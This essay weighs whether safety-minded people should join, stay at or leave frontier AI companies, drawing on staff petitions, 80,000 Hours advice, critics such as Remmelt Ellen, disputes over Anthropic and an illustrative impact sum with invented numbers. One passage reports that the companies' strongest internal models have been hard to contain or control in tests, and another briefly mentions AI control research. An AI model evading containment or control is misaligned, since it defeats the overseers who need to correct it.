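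By then far more employees were willing to sign a public statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), released that July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the early count of signers, and the total has since reached 1,171. About a third of them, 394, worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

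That is ninety times as many people as signed the 2024 letter, but they were asking for something easier to support. They made no demands of their employers and no threats, which helps explain why senior leaders could sign. The statement says each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. More than a thousand insiders were in effect saying they couldn't solve the problem by themselves, which fits poorly with Alexander's view that everything will depend on them.

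The most serious dissent so far is less public. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. Alexander had similar grumbling in mind, but these employees don't agree on a demand, and without one they can't bargain as the staff did in 2023. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

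## Whether to join, stay away or quit

Alexander's suggestion that safety-minded people join AI companies is a claim about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what happens if they don't. A rough sum captures it:

value of joining = (chance × effect) − speed-up − alternative

The chance is the probability that a person will be near an important safety decision when someone makes it. The effect is how much they would improve that decision, compared with whoever would otherwise have the job. The speed-up is the harm they would do by bringing dangerous AI closer than a replacement would. The alternative is the good they could do in the best job elsewhere.

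Nobody has measured any of these, so the numbers below are invented. Each point is a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of catastrophe.

| Person | Chance | Effect | Chance × effect | Speed-up | Alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement-level engineer | 1% | 500 | 5 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| Senior alignment researcher | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 15 | 60 | +25 |
| Exceptional capabilities researcher | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 50 | −250 |

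The engineer should join, but only by a small margin. If the chance drops below 0.8%, the other job is better. The alignment researcher should join unless an outside job is worth more than 85 points. The capabilities researcher would need a 35% chance of being near the decision to make up for the speed-up. These results agree with Alexander's advice, including his exception for geniuses, but they depend on invented numbers. For example, if the engineer's other job were worth five points instead of three, joining would be a mistake.

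Having fewer deciders does not in itself make the reason to join stronger, because each decider has more influence but a random employee is less likely to be one. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, about as many as Anthropic has according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), and that influence over safety totals 10,000 points, shared equally among the deciders. With ten deciders, each has 1,000 points, and a random employee has a 0.2% chance of being one of them. With 100 deciders, each has 100 points, and the chance is 2%. In both cases, the employee's expected influence is two points.

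A new hire is less likely than a random employee to be one of the ten, though, because a company that shrinks the circle that far will probably keep its founders and the people its leaders have trusted for years. The claim that ten people will decide is therefore a weaker reason to join than it sounds, except for someone who could realistically become one of them or would strengthen the alignment team, whose skill matters even if it has no vote. The claim does support Alexander's advice to hurry, since trust takes time to build.

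### Which job, at which company

The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated." Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024) rates some jobs in safety research, governance and information security among the most useful anywhere. It advises anyone who doesn't strongly trust the company's leaders against most other jobs, including sales, marketing and human resources, because they mainly help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer. The best candidates understand the risks, resist social pressure and can afford to quit.

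80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. A job offer is evidence that the company expects you to do the job better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that it can't find enough good people. If so, few people who get an offer could be replaced by someone equally good, and joining speeds up AI progress more than Alexander's advice implies. An anonymous adviser quoted in the guide thinks the effect is still tiny, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, and one more researcher would have added about 1/6,000. The organization is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to excuse harmful work.

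80,000 Hours also says in the guide that wanting to change a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to work there. That is awkward for Alexander, who counts on ordinary employees to grumble and revolt. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Shlegeris cares most about how many safety people a company already has. "Ten is much better than zero," he writes, and he thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from a careless company. Most of the people he knows who left AI companies over insufficient caution did so because they found the work unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere, not as a protest. He usually advises people to stay if their company has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. He considers Anthropic an exception because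 many people there would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more adds less. Working there might still suit someone whose research other companies could use.

His advice therefore favors the companies with the fewest safety staff, which are also likely to give those staff the fewest resources. The net effect of joining one can still be positive, because the first few safety staff would do work that nobody else there would do.

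### The case for staying away

The strictest critics tell engineers never to work at a company that is trying to build superhuman AI. They argue that most safety work at these companies helps make AI more powerful or provides an excuse for doing so. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. It began as an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

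80,000 Hours accepts that the technique arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance. The disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If today's methods are leading toward a solution, improving them may be worth speeding up the field somewhat. But the critics believe no company is close to a solution, in which case an extra researcher mostly lends credibility to a project that will fail.

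Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns for restrictions on AI companies, argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) that a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. A commenter replied that if safety-minded people refused the jobs, less skilled and less worried people would take them, and the companies would still use safety as advertising almost as effectively.

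Ellen answers that this argument covers only one person's choice at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar organizations stopped recommending these jobs, she says, a whole community would learn that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. 80,000 Hours had removed one job listing that Ellen complained about, but it disagreed with her larger argument and maintained that even non-safety jobs could be the best step for some people.

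Ellen is right that individuals weighing their own choice leave out the combined effect of many people following the same advice. Alexander was advising a large readership, and if hundreds of people follow his advice, the companies gain a bigger pool of talent and a better reputation. But hundreds of employees can also bargain together in a way that one can't. Whether the group does more good than harm depends on whether its members would ever use that power. So far, OpenAI's staff have used it only to get their chief executive back.

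Critics also expect insiders to absorb the company's outlook. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a company's safety team largely agrees. The researcher argues that people's views drift toward the median of those around them, and that owning valuable shares gives someone a motive to think the risks are small. Insiders' views could also become more accurate, if the company's staff understand AI better than outsiders do. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company and staying ready to quit. Some insiders remain worried after joining, as public resignations show, but it is hard to know how many stop worrying because people rarely announce it.

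Anthropic's history is the critics' best example of good intentions speeding up AI development. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Several of Anthropic's other founders worked on those models or on the research showing that language models improve predictably as they get larger and are trained with more data and computing power. Google's leaders held back from a comparable effort until ChatGPT alarmed them. Critics conclude that safety-minded people brought the race forward by years and then founded another company to compete in it.

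The usual defense is that somebody else would have done the same a little later. In April 2026, Alexander argued about this on X with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Bensinger was criticizing effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with its resources and supplied early money and staff to two leading AI companies. Bensinger is normally somewhat skeptical that people who worsened the race made much difference, but he thought these people had such an unusual combination of views that others might not have done the same in their place.

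Alexander replied that if critics like Bensinger had got their way, Anthropic would never have existed and no safety-minded people would have joined AI companies. The race would be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them would have a serious alignment team. The world would have gained a couple of years, but he thinks they would have been useless. He cares about the time between the public becoming aware of AI and AI becoming dangerous, and slower progress would have delayed both equally.

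That argument holds only if nothing except AI progress gets the public's attention. Extra years would also have helped the alignment researchers and policy groups already working before the public noticed. Alexander is more persuasive about the present, because the race now exists and nobody can undo it by turning down a job.

### Joining in order to blow the whistle

Some people already at AI companies say in private that they will go public if they see imminent danger. This is a weak reason for a new person to join. Companies worry about leaks and tend to keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a newcomer is unlikely to see more than the worried people already there do. A whistleblower also usually gets only one chance, because the company can move them away from sensitive work even if the law stops it from firing them. That gives them a reason to wait for better evidence,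 perhaps until it is too late. And there may never be a single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders.

A commenter on Ellen's post nevertheless thought a safety-minded person might do more good in a capabilities job. Capabilities researchers may learn about a dangerous advance before the safety team does, and managers can't dismiss a worried engineer as easily as someone whose job is to worry. The commenter thought nobody had blown the whistle because the systems weren't yet dangerous. Ellen objected that waiting until they were dangerous would leave no margin of safety, and suggested that employees expose present harms now, such as illegal material in training data.

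In *AI 2027*, the leak works because the whistleblower has a memo from the alignment team and doesn't have to rely on personal authority to persuade people. The people most likely to receive such a memo have been at the company for years, so the prospect of whistleblowing is a better reason for them to stay than for an outsider to join. It is a poor reason to take a capabilities job, which would speed up AI development immediately and might never offer a chance to warn anyone.

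### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic is a natural choice for safety-minded people who decide to join a company. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was moving there to help design the character of its Claude models.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). It accuses the company of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public." Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports that the organizers also allege that in February Anthropic dropped its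 commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

The signers include leaders of groups that want AI development paused as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can't all want the same thing from Anthropic's employees, and the statement doesn't ask anyone to quit. But if the charge about branding is correct, people who join Anthropic for safety reasons become part of its advertising, as Ellen warned.

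A spokesperson responded to Nolan's article, though not directly to the statement, by saying that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially. There is some evidence for this. 80,000 Hours thinks the responsible scaling policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023 influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. But the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic weakened that policy in February, and competitors can copy that change just as easily.

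People inside Anthropic can agree about the danger and still make different choices. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that both cared more about beating their rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon's resignation made headlines around the world, and in November he addressed more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's offices. For someone deciding whether to quit, such publicity is part of what leaving could achieve, though later resignations will probably get less of it.

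Alexander still opposes a mass resignation of safety-minded employees. In *Against SURA* (October 31, 2026), he argues against the view that they should quit and that their companies should stop work whatever their rivals do. He would prefer a global pause, but wants a backup plan in case governments can't agree on one. Under that plan, companies that take alignment seriously would pause for as long as their joint lead over the others lasted, and spend that time on alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous. It requires those companies to be ahead and to have the best possible alignment teams, which is a more specific reason for employees to stay than he gave in 2025.

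The length of the lead then matters a great deal. Alexander's examples are leads of two and six months, but the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than one month. Suppose the senior alignment researcher's 100 points are based on a six-month lead and shrink in proportion to its length. With a one-month lead, they become about 17 and the total falls from +25 to −58, so the researcher should take the outside job.

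### Whether a moral rule forbids it

Some critics would object to joining even if it seemed likely to do more good than harm. They suspect that helping to build a potentially world-ending technology breaks a deontological bar, a moral rule that good consequences can't justify breaking. Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* (2026) gives the example of a company whose product has an 80% chance of causing disaster and a rival whose product has a 90% chance. Supporting the safer company might help, but it also looks like endorsing evil. In a harsher version, someone had polled people on Twitter about whether they would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as their coworkers.

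Alexander tries several general rules. "Do only what would be good if everyone did it" fails because under it Ukraine would have to abolish its army. The best rule he can find forbids acts that would be bad if everyone did them, unless the norm against them has broken down so badly that those who obey it lose to those who don't. AI companies already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, so any norm against supporting them has broken down. He tentatively concludes that joining the least irresponsible company is not forbidden.

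But he notices that the same rule would let someone take the guard's job, and he doesn't find a way to forbid that while still letting Ukraine keep its army. This is a serious problem, since the critics think the guard's job is the case most like working at an AI company. 80,000 Hours takes the simpler position that if you believe the work is harmful overall, common-sense morality gives you a strong reason not to do it yourself, even if someone else would.

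A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, argues that such a bar applies only to people who believe their company is likely to cause great harm. On this view, an employee who sincerely thinks the company is safe may be wrong about the facts but isn't breaking the rule. Commenters objected that firm rules exist to coordinate people who disagree, and can't do so if everyone applies them according to their own beliefs. The author replied that even the rule against murder depends on intent.

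If the reply is right, it is least helpful to the people Alexander is addressing. They would join because they think the danger is grave, and the rule applies to people who believe that, but not to a colleague who has never worried about AI. They could say that they intend to reduce the harm, but the camp guard could say the same. It then matters whether they really would reduce it, which the sum is meant to estimate.

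### Jobs outside the companies

The *AI 2027* team's career advice, in AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027*, covers policy and forecasting research, technical research, evaluations, information security and journalism. The organizations the team singles out for this work include RAND, GovAI, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research, and none of them is an AI company. The team doesn't tell people already at AI companies to leave, and it refers readers to 80,000 Hours' job board, which has listed jobs at such companies. The team as a whole therefore neither adopted nor rejected Alexander's suggestion.

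Government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute can't match the companies' pay, which makes recruiting harder. But many more people want to join company safety teams than those teams can hire, according to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*. A good applicant might therefore make more difference in government, even in a job with less access to the best models, because the next-best candidate there might be much worse.

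Outside evaluators can say publicly that a company is wrong. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. An evaluator can work on that problem across several companies, though only with the access those companies allow. Outside research takes longer to affect a company's models, because someone inside has to adopt it. But Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which aims to keep AIs from causing harm even if they are misaligned, and the companies later adopted it.

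Critics of joining think policy work is the most neglected option. Many policymakers express worry in private. A law for a one-year takeoff has to be drafted in advance, so a policy researcher is most useful before the takeoff and an insider during it. Someone who expects a slow or late takeoff therefore has more reason to work outside the companies.

Moving between the two can be awkward. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may distrust former company employees, especially those who still own shares. Benton's move suggests that evaluators, at least, don't always mind.
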